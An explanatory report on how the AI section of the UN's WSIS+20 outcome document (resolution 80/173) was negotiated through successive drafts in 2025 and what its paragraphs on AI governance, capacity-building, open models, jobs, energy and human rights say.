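# What the WSIS+20 outcome document says about artificial intelligence

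## The summit process and the UN's earlier decisions on AI

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a United Nations summit on how all countries, especially poor ones, could share in the benefits of digital technology. Governments met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005, and the follow-up process they began is still running. In 2025 the UN General Assembly reviewed the summit's results after twenty years. The review, known as WSIS+20, ended on 17 December 2025 with resolution 80/173, titled *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*. The resolution has 127 paragraphs. Paragraphs 84 to 87 form its section on artificial intelligence, and passages on open models, jobs and energy use also mention AI.

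Most of the substance of those four paragraphs comes from outside the summit process. States had already agreed on AI commitments in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and in August 2025 they created two UN bodies to carry out part of the compact. Understanding the AI section therefore requires knowing both the UN's long history of work on the internet and development and its shorter history of work on AI.

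### What the summit set up

The Geneva summit produced a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action. Switzerland's ambassador to the UN, Peter Maurer, later sent both to the General Assembly with his *Letter dated 7 October 2004 from the Permanent Representative of Switzerland* (2004). The Declaration opens with a vision of a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented Information Society" in which anyone can create, find and use information. Later WSIS texts repeat this vision almost word for word. States linked the new technologies to the development goals of ending extreme poverty and getting every child through primary school, and the Plan's ten targets for 2015 included connecting villages, schools and hospitals.

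The Plan sorts the work into eleven "action lines", numbered C1 to C11, on subjects such as infrastructure, capacity-building, security, media and ethics. C7 is divided into eight applications, from e-government to e-science. Counting these separately gives the 18 policy areas mentioned in *The World Summit on the Information Society*, a retrospective column from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network. The column, by the lead author of an official UN report for the twenty-year review, describes the action lines as areas for policy discussion rather than new institutions.

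At Tunis, governments agreed on the Tunis Agenda, which the UN General Assembly's *Report of the World Summit on the Information Society* (2006) reproduces. Its annex lists UN agencies as possible "facilitators" for each action line. It lists the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, for infrastructure and security, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, for media. Governments attached two conditions relevant to AI. Agencies were to work within resources already approved, and the follow-up was not to require new operational bodies.

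Two bodies handle most of that follow-up:

- The UN Group on the Information Society coordinates the UN agencies that work on the summit's goals.
- The Commission on Science and Technology for Development, an intergovernmental body under the UN's Economic and Social Council, reviews progress towards those goals.

The summit's other legacy is "multistakeholder" participation, in which companies, civil society groups, international organisations and technical experts take part alongside governments. More than 6,200 people from civil society and more than 4,800 from business attended the Tunis meeting. These groups have never had an equal say with governments, however. They can speak and submit proposals, but governments negotiate and adopt the resolutions. Under the Geneva Declaration, policy authority over public questions about the internet is a sovereign right of states, and the Internet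 Governance Forum, the annual meeting that the Tunis Agenda created, has no oversight function.

The timing of the 2025 review had nothing to do with AI. The Tunis Agenda asked the General Assembly for a review in 2015, and that review in turn asked for another one in 2025. In March 2025 the Assembly settled the format, which CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on WSIS+20 review modalities* summarises: a two-day high-level meeting on 16 and 17 December, after negotiations among governments that would take outside input into account. (CADE is a civil society project on digital governance.)

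### AI in the 2003, 2005 and 2015 texts

The two Geneva texts don't mention artificial intelligence, and neither do the Tunis Commitment and the Tunis Agenda. The closest the Geneva texts come is "machine translation tools", in a list of language technologies that also includes electronic dictionaries and multilingual search engines.

Resolution 70/125, the UN General Assembly's earlier *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2016), dates from December 2015, ten years after Tunis. None of its substantive sections discusses AI either. One paragraph lists technologies that were in their infancy at the time of Tunis and had since become important for development, including smartphones, cloud computing, social media and big data, but not AI.

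Even so, much of what states later asked for on AI has a precedent in these documents. The Geneva Declaration urges awareness of open-source software as a way to widen access and choice. The Tunis Agenda says that training for regulators and other public employees is underfunded. The 2015 resolution notes that digital technology makes some jobs obsolete and has environmental costs. Several of these passages closely resemble what the 2025 text says about AI.

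The older texts address misuse of networks, such as spam, cybercrime and breaches of privacy, and the risk of people being left out, but they contain little concern about the technology itself. The APC column similarly criticizes the summit's texts as highly optimistic, with little attention to potential risks. The WSIS framework was therefore well suited to questions about who has access to AI and who has the skills to use it, but it offered much less on how to govern a powerful model.

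### What states agreed on AI in the Global Digital Compact

The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact covers digital cooperation in general, and the international governance of AI is one of its main objectives.

States decided to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and impacts. They also decided to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to bring together governments and other stakeholders alongside existing UN meetings.

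The rest concerned AI capacity-building, which means giving countries the skills, computing power, data and models they need to use, develop and govern AI. States encouraged international partnerships for training and for access to open models and computing power. They also committed to using existing UN and multistakeholder mechanisms to narrow the AI divide, the gap between and within countries in access to AI and the ability to develop it. They asked the Secretary-General for a report on voluntary ways to finance this work, but no state promised any money.

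The Compact also changed the position of WSIS, which had been the UN's main reference point on digital policy for two decades. According to the APC column, it no longer is, and the Compact went further on subjects including AI and data. When the WSIS+20 negotiations began, states already had UN language on AI that they had agreed less than a year earlier, and they had to work out how much of it belonged in a second document.

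### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Compact left most practical questions about the two new bodies open, including who would sit on the Panel, who would choose them, how often the Dialogue would meet, and what it would produce. Consultations started in January 2025, and the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, gathered what member states had said in two rounds of them. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes several months of negotiation before the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's record shows that it did so without a vote.

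The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) restricts both bodies to AI in the non-military domain.

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. Its main product is an annual summary report, and it can also produce thematic briefs if it sees a need for them. The Panel synthesises existing research rather than doing new research. Its report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means it can set out what the evidence shows but isn't meant to tell governments what to do about it. The Panel presents the report at the Global Dialogue and can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

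The Assembly set rules to keep the Panel independent and geographically mixed. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

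The Global Dialogue is a meeting, held once a year for at most two days and alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments and other stakeholders attend the same plenary, which includes a high-level segment for governments. The Assembly gave it seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including access to high-performance computing;
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
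- whether different countries' approaches to governing AI can work together;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*, the Dialogue's formal launch took place on 25 September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual high-level week. Resolution 79/325 scheduled the first full Dialogue for Geneva in 2026, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit, and the second for New York in 2027.

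The Dialogue's mandate is modest. It can't adopt rules, and its standard output is a summary that its two co-chairs write, so no government has to agree to the contents. The 2027 meeting goes a little further, because its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result would be a negotiated text of sorts, which would feed into a high-level review of the Compact. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the terms of reference of both bodies should continue.

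The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue within existing resources, drawing on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, among others. Travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions. UN agencies coordinate their AI work through the Working Group, and the December resolution gives it a task of its own.

### How to read a General Assembly resolution

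General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly makes recommendations to governments, and its decisions take direct effect mainly inside the UN, for instance on the budget or the creation of UN bodies. This applies to the Compact and to resolutions 79/325 and 80/173. A government that ignores them may still face political consequences.

Adoption without a vote means that no state insisted on a vote, but some states may still disagree with parts of the text. A state that does can let the text through and record its reservations in a statement called an explanation of position.

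Within a resolution, much depends on the verb. The table gives the usual reading of seven of them, with examples from resolution 80/173.

| Verb | Usual force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| decide | The Assembly uses its own authority, and something changes as a result | The Internet Governance Forum becomes a permanent UN forum (paragraph 99) |
| request | An instruction, normally to the UN Secretariat or another UN body | Action line facilitators must write implementation road maps and report in 2027 (paragraph 113) |
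| call upon | A firm appeal, to UN bodies, states or companies | All stakeholders should promote digital skills (paragraph 61) |
| encourage | A milder appeal | Stakeholders should add their projects to a WSIS database (paragraph 107) |
| welcome | Approval of something that exists or is under way | More than 170 national, regional and youth internet governance forums have emerged (paragraph 97) |
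| reaffirm | Repetition of an earlier commitment | States still hold to the 2003 vision (paragraph 1) |
| note | A neutral mention | The UN has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (paragraph 109) |

The ranking of most of these verbs is diplomatic custom, and drafters don't follow it perfectly. Resolution 80/173 is written in the name of ministers and heads of delegation, so in paragraph 127 they "request" the General Assembly, which is made up of their own governments, to hold another review in 2035. A verb's effect also depends on who is addressed. A "request" to the Secretary-General normally produces a report, but an appeal to "all stakeholders" makes nobody in particular responsible. A strong verb can also come with a phrase such as "within existing resources", which means the task must be done without new money.

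"Note" is different, because the UN General Assembly has ruled on what it means. In decision 55/488, *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”*, adopted on 7 September 2001, the Assembly reiterated that both phrases are "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval".

The ruling applies to "note" used alone, when states only acknowledge that a body or an agreement exists. An added phrase can change the meaning. In the 2015 resolution, for example, states plainly expressed a view when they wrote that they "note with concern" the difficulties of a fund for digital development.

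The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024. When states finished paragraph 84 of the WSIS+20 outcome document in December 2025, they chose to "note" the Compact's approach to AI. That wording leaves the 2024 adoption in place but adds no new endorsement.

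## How the AI paragraphs changed between August and December 2025

Two ambassadors, Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya and Suela Janina of Albania, led the negotiations on the WSIS+20 outcome document as co-facilitators, drafting the text and revising it as governments and others commented. Afnic, which runs France's .fr internet domain, dates their appointment to April 2025 and the first draft, known as the Zero Draft, to 29 August. Four revisions followed, the last of them four days before adoption.

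| Draft | Date (2025) | AI paragraphs | Main changes in the AI section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Draft | 29 August | 97–102 | Lists concerns about AI; requests a research programme and a fellowship for officials from the Secretary-General |
| Rev1 | 7 November | 81–85 | Drops the concerns; notes a report on financing AI capacity-building |
| Rev2 | 3 December | 83–87 | Drops the financing report; adds open models, training data and compute; gives both schemes to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI |
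| Rev3 | 11 December | 84–87 | Merges the two schemes into a softer request to map existing work, fill gaps and report to the Global Dialogue |
| Rev4 | 13 December | 84–87 | Restores the fellowship for officials; "notes" the Compact's approaches and the Scientific Panel |

### The Zero Draft

The AI section of the UN's *Zero Draft* (2025) began with a paragraph on AI's growing effect on society. It acknowledged concerns about possible harm to employment, the environment, human rights and "information integrity" (roughly, the reliability of public information). In the second paragraph, states would reaffirm the approach to AI governance in the Global Digital Compact. The third covered making better use of UN agencies' existing resources for AI capacity-building, including mapping the field and reporting on progress.

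Both new proposals were requests to the Secretary-General. One was for an AI research programme to increase research expertise in the Global South. The other was for a fellowship that would give government officials, especially from developing countries, enough technical knowledge to take part in international AI governance. Both had to be funded from existing resources.

The section's last paragraph was already out of date when the draft appeared. In it, states welcomed "the work that is underway" to establish the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but the General Assembly had created both bodies three days earlier. Later edits garbled the sentence on the Panel. From Rev2 onwards, including in Rev4, it referred to "the establishment within the United Nations of the work that is underway" to establish the Panel.

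AI also came up in three places outside its own section:

- Paragraph 20 listed open AI models among "digital public goods", alongside open-source software and open data.
- Paragraph 40 said that states expected automation, robotics and AI to displace some professional, clerical and manual work.
- Paragraph 50 expressed concern about AI's energy use, among other causes of rising consumption, and called for global reporting standards on environmental impacts.

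### What governments, UN agencies and civil society asked for

By mid-October the co-facilitators had received more than 90 written comments on the Zero Draft, according to a consultation transcript from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025).

The G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, had set out its priorities before the Zero Draft existed. CADE's *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review* reports the group's warning that AI, cloud computing and cross-border data flows could create new layers of exclusion. The group wanted more capacity-building, predictable and affordable funding, and recognition of each state's sovereignty over its digital policies. During the negotiations, G77 members pressed for stronger commitments on AI capacity-building and technology transfer, according to *WSIS+20* (2025), a review of the outcome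 by Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights and digital policy.

The United States sent back its edits on 21 October, reserving its position on every paragraph of the AI section. It proposed weaker verbs, so that states would "recall" the Compact's approach to AI instead of reaffirming it, and "acknowledge" the work on the Panel and the Dialogue instead of welcoming it. The Zero Draft expected AI to have an impact on many aspects of society, and the United States wanted to call these impacts "beneficial". It also drafted a more optimistic paragraph on jobs, about new skills, higher productivity and new types of employment. But it added misuse by malicious actors to a general paragraph on the dangers of emerging technologies.

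The UN human rights office focused its edits to the UN's *Zero Draft* (2025) on general provisions that would also cover AI. For instance, it asked states to identify and reduce risks across the life cycle of digital technologies. It also wanted a mandate to report annually on human rights and the information society. It added no wording to the AI paragraphs themselves.

UNESCO, by contrast, wanted a longer AI section. It proposed adding a paragraph on bias in AI systems and gender-balanced development teams, and a reference to its own Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It also suggested that the Secretary-General pick a UN agency to run the research programme and the fellowship, and spelled out what officials should learn, such as how to regulate AI, buy it and assess its risks. The later drafts of the AI section contain neither the paragraph on bias nor the reference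 to the Recommendation.

Civil society groups were fairly positive about the Zero Draft as a whole. In its *Input to the Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS welcomed the draft as an advance on an earlier outline. The Global Digital Justice Forum, another coalition, was more worried about a few global companies and governments accumulating power. According to CADE's *GDJF calls for rights-based data governance, accountability in AI*, the forum asked for mechanisms to hold those responsible for AI and data systems to account.

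### Rev1 and the missing concerns

Rev1 appeared on 7 November as the UN's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). It no longer included the paragraph of concerns about AI, and the section now opened with the Compact.

The deletion may have been made partly to save space. The co-facilitators had shortened the whole text, and the AI section started sixteen paragraphs earlier. Some of the concerns also survived elsewhere. Paragraph 33 still mentioned that AI could displace workers, but it now added that AI could create jobs and included a new commitment to safeguard employment rights and welfare. Paragraph 42 kept the concern about AI's energy demand but lost the call for reporting standards. Rev1 referred to "digital and emerging technologies" without naming AI when it addressed human rights and the manipulation of information.

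The co-facilitators kept the two requests to the Secretary-General and added support for the Scientific Panel's work to the research programme's purposes. They rewrote the paragraph on UN resources to focus on the needs of developing countries, including access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing. They also removed "balanced geographic representation" from the description of the Panel, whose terms of reference already contained rules on its membership. The only new item was a mention of the Secretary-General's report on voluntary financing for AI capacity-building, which states had requested in the Compact.

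At a consultation on 14 November, stakeholders asked the co-facilitators to restore deleted passages on privacy, surveillance and other subjects, and to strengthen the AI section (UN DESA, 2025). Youth networks wanted a role in AI governance.

More detailed proposals followed on 20 November, in civil society recommendations that Global Partners Digital (2025) published. These would have restored the list of concerns and added a "precautionary approach" to AI governance, from the extraction of data to the training and use of models. They would also have committed states to protecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems and called on them to avoid or stop using certain systems. None of these proposals, including the list of concerns, made it into the AI section.

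### The arguments over neutrality and duplication

Governments were due to start negotiating in New York on about 19 November, according to the UN Group on the Information Society's transcript of a meeting two days earlier (UNGIS, 2025). They had to settle, among other things, how much a WSIS text should include about AI at all.

According to Global Partners Digital, the European Union and others wanted to preserve the framework's "technological neutrality" and keep the text consistent with the Compact's approach to AI. Neutrality here means that the WSIS framework deals with conditions such as infrastructure, skills and regulation, whatever the technology. Supporters say this has made the framework adaptable to very different countries and kept it relevant for twenty years. A section full of AI programmes would fit poorly with that approach, especially in a document meant to last until 2035.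 The G77 wanted the text to be specific because, in its view, AI threatened to widen gaps that the summit had set out to close.

The other objection was that the proposed fellowship and research programmes might repeat existing work. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports substantial discussion of the programmes, with some member states sharing this concern and others supporting the programmes as a way to build capacity in AI. It doesn't name the states on either side.

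A broader version of this worry predated the Zero Draft. The European University Institute's School of Transnational Governance (EUI STG, 2025) argued that the Compact, the work of the Secretary-General's AI advisory board, and WSIS were competing UN frameworks on AI governance. It saw their priorities as differing across development, human rights and security, and wanted the Zero Draft to bring the frameworks together. Several participants at the November consultation likewise asked for coherence across UN processes without duplication.

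The duplication argument is stronger for governance than for training. States had just created the Panel and the Dialogue, and any new WSIS body on AI governance would have overlapped with them. Whether a fellowship would overlap with anything depended on which courses UN agencies already ran and who could attend them. In Rev3, the co-facilitators proposed that UN agencies answer that question.

### Rev2 and Rev3

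The UN (2025) published Rev2 on 3 December, about two weeks before the high-level meeting (CADE, *Revision 2 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released*, 2025). EuroDIG (2025), a European forum on internet governance, described Rev2's AI section as largely rewritten to reflect related work across the UN.

The biggest addition was a fuller paragraph on international partnerships. Rev1 had mentioned training programmes and small businesses, and Rev2 added access to open AI models and systems, open training data and compute (the computing power needed to build and run AI), as well as help with training and developing models. States had already encouraged such partnerships in the Compact, so the co-facilitators could make the text more specific without introducing much that was new. The change did more for the text's coherence than for its neutrality, because the paragraph was now more specific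 to AI than anything in Rev1.

The co-facilitators redirected the requests for the two training schemes from the Secretary-General to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. They also changed the research programme to a research fellowship and dropped the requirement to consult member states about the officials' fellowship. Global Partners Digital sees the choice of an existing group as a sign that the outcome mostly followed the approach of the EU and others.

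Rev2 no longer mentioned the report on financing AI capacity-building. Countries disagreed about financing throughout the review. According to Global Partners Digital, G77 members wanted new financial mechanisms for digital development, the United States opposed creating any, and the EU and others preferred to improve the use of existing ones. Global Partners Digital doesn't link this dispute, which was about digital development in general, to the omission of the AI report.

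In Rev3, which the UN (2025) dated 11 December, the two requests became one paragraph with a much weaker verb. States would only "encourage" the Working Group and the action line facilitators to do three things:

- map the UN's existing capacity-building initiatives;
- identify gaps and address them;
- report to the first Global Dialogue in 2026.

The Zero Draft had already listed mapping among the ways to improve the UN's AI training. Now UN agencies would map what existed before adding to it, a reasonable response to the fear of duplication. The research fellowship remained as one possible way to fill gaps, but the fellowship for officials was reduced to "targeted capacity building". All of this was to happen "within existing mandates and resources". Outside the AI section, Rev3 added water consumption to the concern about the environmental effects of digital technology.

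### Rev4 and the last days of negotiation

By then the talks were in trouble over much more than AI. CircleID's *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape* describes negotiators going through the text line by line at UN headquarters. On 11 December most of the 127 paragraphs were in brackets, which usually mark wording that states have not agreed.

The co-facilitators put Rev3 under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed if no state objects before a deadline. A few governments objected. When the negotiators met again on the afternoon of 12 December, 55 paragraphs were in dispute, and the United States said it could not support the document. According to CircleID, the whole review was close to collapse.

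The UN (2025) published Rev4 the next day. Rev4 changed three of the four AI paragraphs, all but the one on partnerships, open models and compute.

The wording on AI governance became weaker. States would now "note the approaches" to AI governance in the Compact, where every earlier draft had "reaffirm the approach". They would also "note" the Scientific Panel, which they had welcomed in every earlier draft, but they would still "welcome" the Global Dialogue. The co-facilitators made similar changes on other subjects in the same draft. They changed the paragraph on the Compact's approach to data governance in the same way, and they replaced "acknowledge" with "note" for the human rights office's advisory work on technology.

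These changes go in the same direction as the US edits of October but don't match them exactly. The United States had proposed "recall" and "acknowledge", and had wanted the weaker verb for the Dialogue as well as the Panel. Several governments had objected to Rev3, so the resemblance doesn't establish who asked for the new verbs.

The text on training became firmer. "Encourage" became "call upon", and the fellowship for government officials returned by name. The research fellowship became "research programs" again. The Working Group now had the main responsibility and was to consult the action line facilitators, who had been equal partners in Rev3. The phrase "within existing mandates and resources" disappeared from the paragraph, although the Working Group was still supposed to draw on existing UN capacities. Together, the changes look like a trade in which states that disliked the Compact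 got less endorsement of it and developing countries got a more definite fellowship. They could equally have resulted from separate objections to separate paragraphs.

Afnic reports that Rev4, like Rev3, failed to win agreement, and that the President of the General Assembly then intervened, which led to adoption without a vote on 17 December. At least part of the remaining dispute was about the Internet Governance Forum. Some states wanted it to have a separate segment for governments, and others feared that this would weaken its multistakeholder character. Rev4 included such a segment, which became a "dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders" in the adopted text. According to CADE's description of the adopted text, the Working Group's task on AI kept the main elements it had in Rev4: a mapping exercise, a fellowship for officials, and research programmes.

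## What the adopted resolution says about AI

The AI section of the UN text has fewer than 300 words, and only three paragraphs outside it mention AI by name. The human rights provisions that apply to AI are in paragraphs that don't name it.

### Paragraph 84: the Global Digital Compact

Paragraph 84 is one sentence long. States use the neutral verb "note" to refer to the Compact's "approaches to international governance of artificial intelligence" and do not restate them.

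States gave the Compact more weight elsewhere in the resolution. In paragraph 113 they request that the action line facilitators link their road maps to the Compact's commitments, and in paragraph 122 they request a joint road map for WSIS and the Compact. Neither paragraph excludes the Compact's commitments on AI, so a UN agency that wants to pursue them through a WSIS action line can cite paragraph 113, despite the neutral verb in paragraph 84.

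### Paragraph 85: partnerships, open models and compute

In paragraph 85, member states "encourage the development of international partnerships" on AI capacity-building. The partnerships would run training programmes, help countries train and develop models, and bring small businesses into the digital economy. They would also widen access to "open artificial intelligence models and systems, open training data and compute". An open model is one that its developers let others download, run and adapt.

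Models and data are much easier to share than compute. Once a developer has published a model, people in another country can copy it at little cost. To provide compute, someone has to buy chips, house them and pay for the electricity. Paragraph 85 doesn't say who would provide any of this, how much, or by when.

The paragraph's second sentence has a firmer verb because states commit themselves: "We will leverage existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms" to bridge AI divides, widen access to AI applications and build skills in high-performance computing in developing countries. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, uses nearly the same words to describe a subject for the Global Dialogue. The promise covers only existing mechanisms, so a state can keep it without creating or paying for anything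 new.

Open models also appear in paragraph 17, where states list them among "digital public goods" and recognize a need for more investment in such goods. The goods must "adhere to privacy and other applicable international laws, standards and best practices". That condition could exclude a model trained on unlawfully collected personal data. States didn't define "open", which could mean that developers publish only the finished model or that they also publish the training data and code. They also didn't address the main safety objection to open models, that a developer can't recall one after people have downloaded it.

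### The AI divide and the older digital divides

Paragraph 85 doesn't define "artificial intelligence divides", but paragraph 10 helps clarify the term. In it, states express concern about divides "in the development of, access to and use of digital technologies". Because this list includes development, a country that couldn't build or adapt its own AI systems would still be disadvantaged, even if all its people used foreign ones.

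An open model is of little direct use to someone who can't get online. In paragraph 16, states are "deeply concerned" that a third of the world's population has no internet access. According to the ITU figures in paragraph 21, 94 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries. Many of those who can get online find little content in their own language, which paragraph 16 also mentions.

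In paragraph 31, states recognize that countries can't take a fair part in digital markets without "efforts to tackle concentrations of technological capacity and market power". This is the closest the resolution comes to addressing the few companies that own the most compute and the strongest models. The partnerships in paragraph 85 could give more people access to AI without changing that ownership. Efforts under paragraph 31 would go further, but states didn't assign them to competition authorities, a UN body or anyone else.

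### Paragraph 86: mapping, a fellowship and research programmes

Paragraph 86 is the only one in the AI section that gives a named body a task with a date.

States "call upon" the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to do the work "in consultation with the action line facilitators". The paragraph does not require governments to do anything. According to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, the group has more than 50 UN entities as members. ITU and UNESCO lead it jointly, and it reports to a committee on programmes within the UN system, according to UN CEB's *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. (CEB is the board on which the heads of UN organisations coordinate their work.) Both lead agencies are also action line facilitators, so some of those consulted already belong to the group.

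The group has to map the UN's existing capacity-building initiatives, "identify potential gaps and address them". The description of the mapping doesn't mention AI, but the context makes it clear enough that AI capacity-building is meant, and ITU's online hub for the exercise treats it as a survey of AI training. To address the gaps, the group is to establish, among other things, a fellowship for government officials and research programmes.

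States seem to have wanted the group to create a fellowship whatever the mapping found, since they named it before anyone had done the mapping. India and the United States both read the request that way in their statements at the adoption meeting, although India welcomed the fellowship and the United States opposed it. On a stricter reading, the group needs to create one only if the mapping reveals a gap that a fellowship would fill. On either reading, the group decides how many officials to accept, how long they study and what they learn.

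The fellowship is for government officials, and the work as a whole has "a particular focus on developing countries", which gives those countries priority without excluding others. The reason for training officials is in paragraph 5, where states recognize that many developing countries face financial, technical and institutional barriers to taking part in international digital policy-making. People outside government could benefit from the research programmes, but paragraph 86 doesn't specify who may join them.

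The group must report at the first Global Dialogue, in 2026. That meeting was due in Geneva in July, which gave the agencies about seven months. The resolution sets no deadline for opening the fellowship to applicants.

A drawback of choosing the Dialogue is that it does not have to report to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which reviews progress on WSIS. Several other tasks in the resolution end with such a report. States can still check what has been done, because paragraph 124 requires the Secretary-General to report every two years, through the Commission, on how UN bodies and others have followed up the resolution.

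The group must work by "leveraging existing United Nations system-wide capacities", which in practice means using the staff, courses and budgets that agencies already have. States promised no funding of their own.

### The costs announced at adoption

Before the General Assembly adopts a text that requires spending, the UN Secretariat tells it what the extra work will cost. The Secretariat's statement on this resolution appears in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), a transcript of the adoption meeting from an online observatory of digital policy. The figures add up to $1,429,100:

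| Part of the Secretariat | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Department of Economic and Social Affairs, including six posts | $1,266,400 |
| Department for General Assembly and Conference Management | $153,200 |
| Department of Global Communications | $5,500 |
| UN Office at Geneva | $4,000 |

None of this cost is for AI. The Secretariat attributed all of it to paragraphs 99 and 103, in which states make the Internet Governance Forum permanent and call for it to have a stronger secretariat. The only other possible cost it raised was for the 2035 review, which it couldn't yet estimate. The Secretariat also warned that carrying out the resolution would depend on the UN having enough cash.

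The Secretariat treated the Forum and the fellowship differently in its budgeting because of the resolution's wording. In paragraph 99, states ask for "appropriate staffing and resources" for the Forum, and the Secretariat budgeted for six posts. In paragraph 86, they point the Working Group to existing capacities, and the Secretariat announced no cost. The fellowship will still cost money. ITU and UNESCO have their own budgets, and donors can contribute, but the resolution doesn't oblige them to.

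Paragraph 67 might also eventually lead to money for AI. In it, states invite ITU to set up a task force on financing digital development in developing countries. The task force is to report in 2027, and it too has to work within existing resources. ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* reproduces this mandate alongside three others for the UN Group on the Information Society. AI isn't mentioned in any of them, but the task force could still include compute or AI training in its recommendations.

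### Paragraph 87: the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The first sentence of paragraph 87 still has the garbled wording from Rev2. In it, states note the establishment of "the work that is under way" to create the Scientific Panel. The Assembly had already created the Panel in August, as the United Nations confirms on its page about the Panel. The mistake does not affect the Panel, whose mandate comes from the August resolution.

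The paragraph on the Panel and the Dialogue is easy to misread, partly because the verb changes halfway through. States "note" the Panel but "welcome the initiation" of the Dialogue. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported in its summary that the document welcomes the establishment of both, which overstates the support for the Panel.

Paragraph 87 assigns neither body any new tasks. It contains the AI section's only use of the word "risk", in a description of the Panel's "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". The AI section states that many countries lack access to AI, but it does not describe what AI might do to people who have it.

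### Jobs, energy and water

In paragraph 34 of the resolution, states note that automation, robotics and AI are likely to change the labour market, "potentially displacing some roles" and creating others. They say they are "determined to ensure that these developments serve to complement and augment human labour".

That is a strong statement of intent, but it includes no measures such as retraining, unemployment insurance or consultation with workers. The resolution also omits Rev1's commitment to safeguard employment rights. The nearest practical help is in paragraph 61, which calls on all stakeholders to promote digital skills, partly so that people can find work. Training may help people whose jobs are changing, but it doesn't protect workers whose employers have already replaced them with software.

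In paragraph 43, states express concern about growing demand for energy and water, and they name "rapid growth in artificial intelligence" as one cause, along with data centres, data traffic, connected devices and equipment manufacturing. They want to address climate change and the security and affordability of energy supplies. These aims can conflict, for instance when a new data centre competes with households for electricity, and the paragraph doesn't rank them.

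Paragraphs 46 and 47 call for action but don't mention AI. States urge governments and companies to develop international standards for sustainable digital products, and they aim for infrastructure designed with the environment in mind, which would cover data centres. But neither paragraph requires companies to publish how much electricity or water they use to train or run a model, and without those figures governments can't easily tell how much of the demand for electricity and water comes from AI.

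### Human rights

The AI section doesn't mention human rights. Protection comes from five paragraphs on technology in general:

- **Oversight (13).** States recognize the need to identify and reduce risks and "to ensure human oversight of technology". They also want a "human-centric approach" from design to use.
- **Safeguards (70).** States will uphold human rights law "throughout the life cycle of digital and emerging technologies". They commit to safeguards against harm, including human rights due diligence (checking for possible violations and acting to prevent them), oversight and remedies.
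- **Companies (71).** States call upon the private sector and others to build respect for human rights into new technologies, from conception to regulation, and to provide a remedy for abuses.
- **Surveillance (74).** Governments should use surveillance technologies only when this is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and victims should have access to a remedy.
- **Information manipulation (78).** States recognize that digital and emerging technologies can help people manipulate information, and they promise to cooperate against disinformation and to protect democratic processes.

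All of this applies to AI. States list AI in paragraph 34 as an example of "emerging technologies", so a government can't plausibly argue that AI is outside paragraph 70.

Much of the wording predates the review. Paragraph 71 repeats, almost word for word, a passage from the UN General Assembly's resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023). Paragraph 74 is close to another passage from that resolution but has a wider scope. The 2023 passage refers to "targeted surveillance technologies", which suggests tools for spying on particular people. Paragraph 74 omits "targeted", so it clearly covers a system that scans the faces of everyone in a square. Civil society groups had asked for a surveillance safeguard of this kind in the November recommendations that Global Partners Digital published, and they got most of what they asked for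 on this point.

There is a good case for general wording. Human rights treaties don't mention AI either, yet they bind the states that have joined them whatever technology those states use. General wording also avoids disputes over whether a particular program counts as AI, and it is less likely to become outdated before the next review in 2035. In paragraph 70, states also say they "will uphold" the law and "commit" to safeguards, and nothing they promise in the AI section would protect anyone's rights as directly.

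Paragraph 70 gives officials little guidance on harms that arise from the way AI works. Suppose a government uses a model to decide who receives a welfare payment, and the model wrongly rejects more applicants from one ethnic group because of flaws in its training data. The paragraph covers this case, since states have committed to due diligence and remedies, but it doesn't tell officials to test the model for bias or to inform applicants that a model made the decision. Applicants who don't know a model made the decision are unlikely to seek a remedy.

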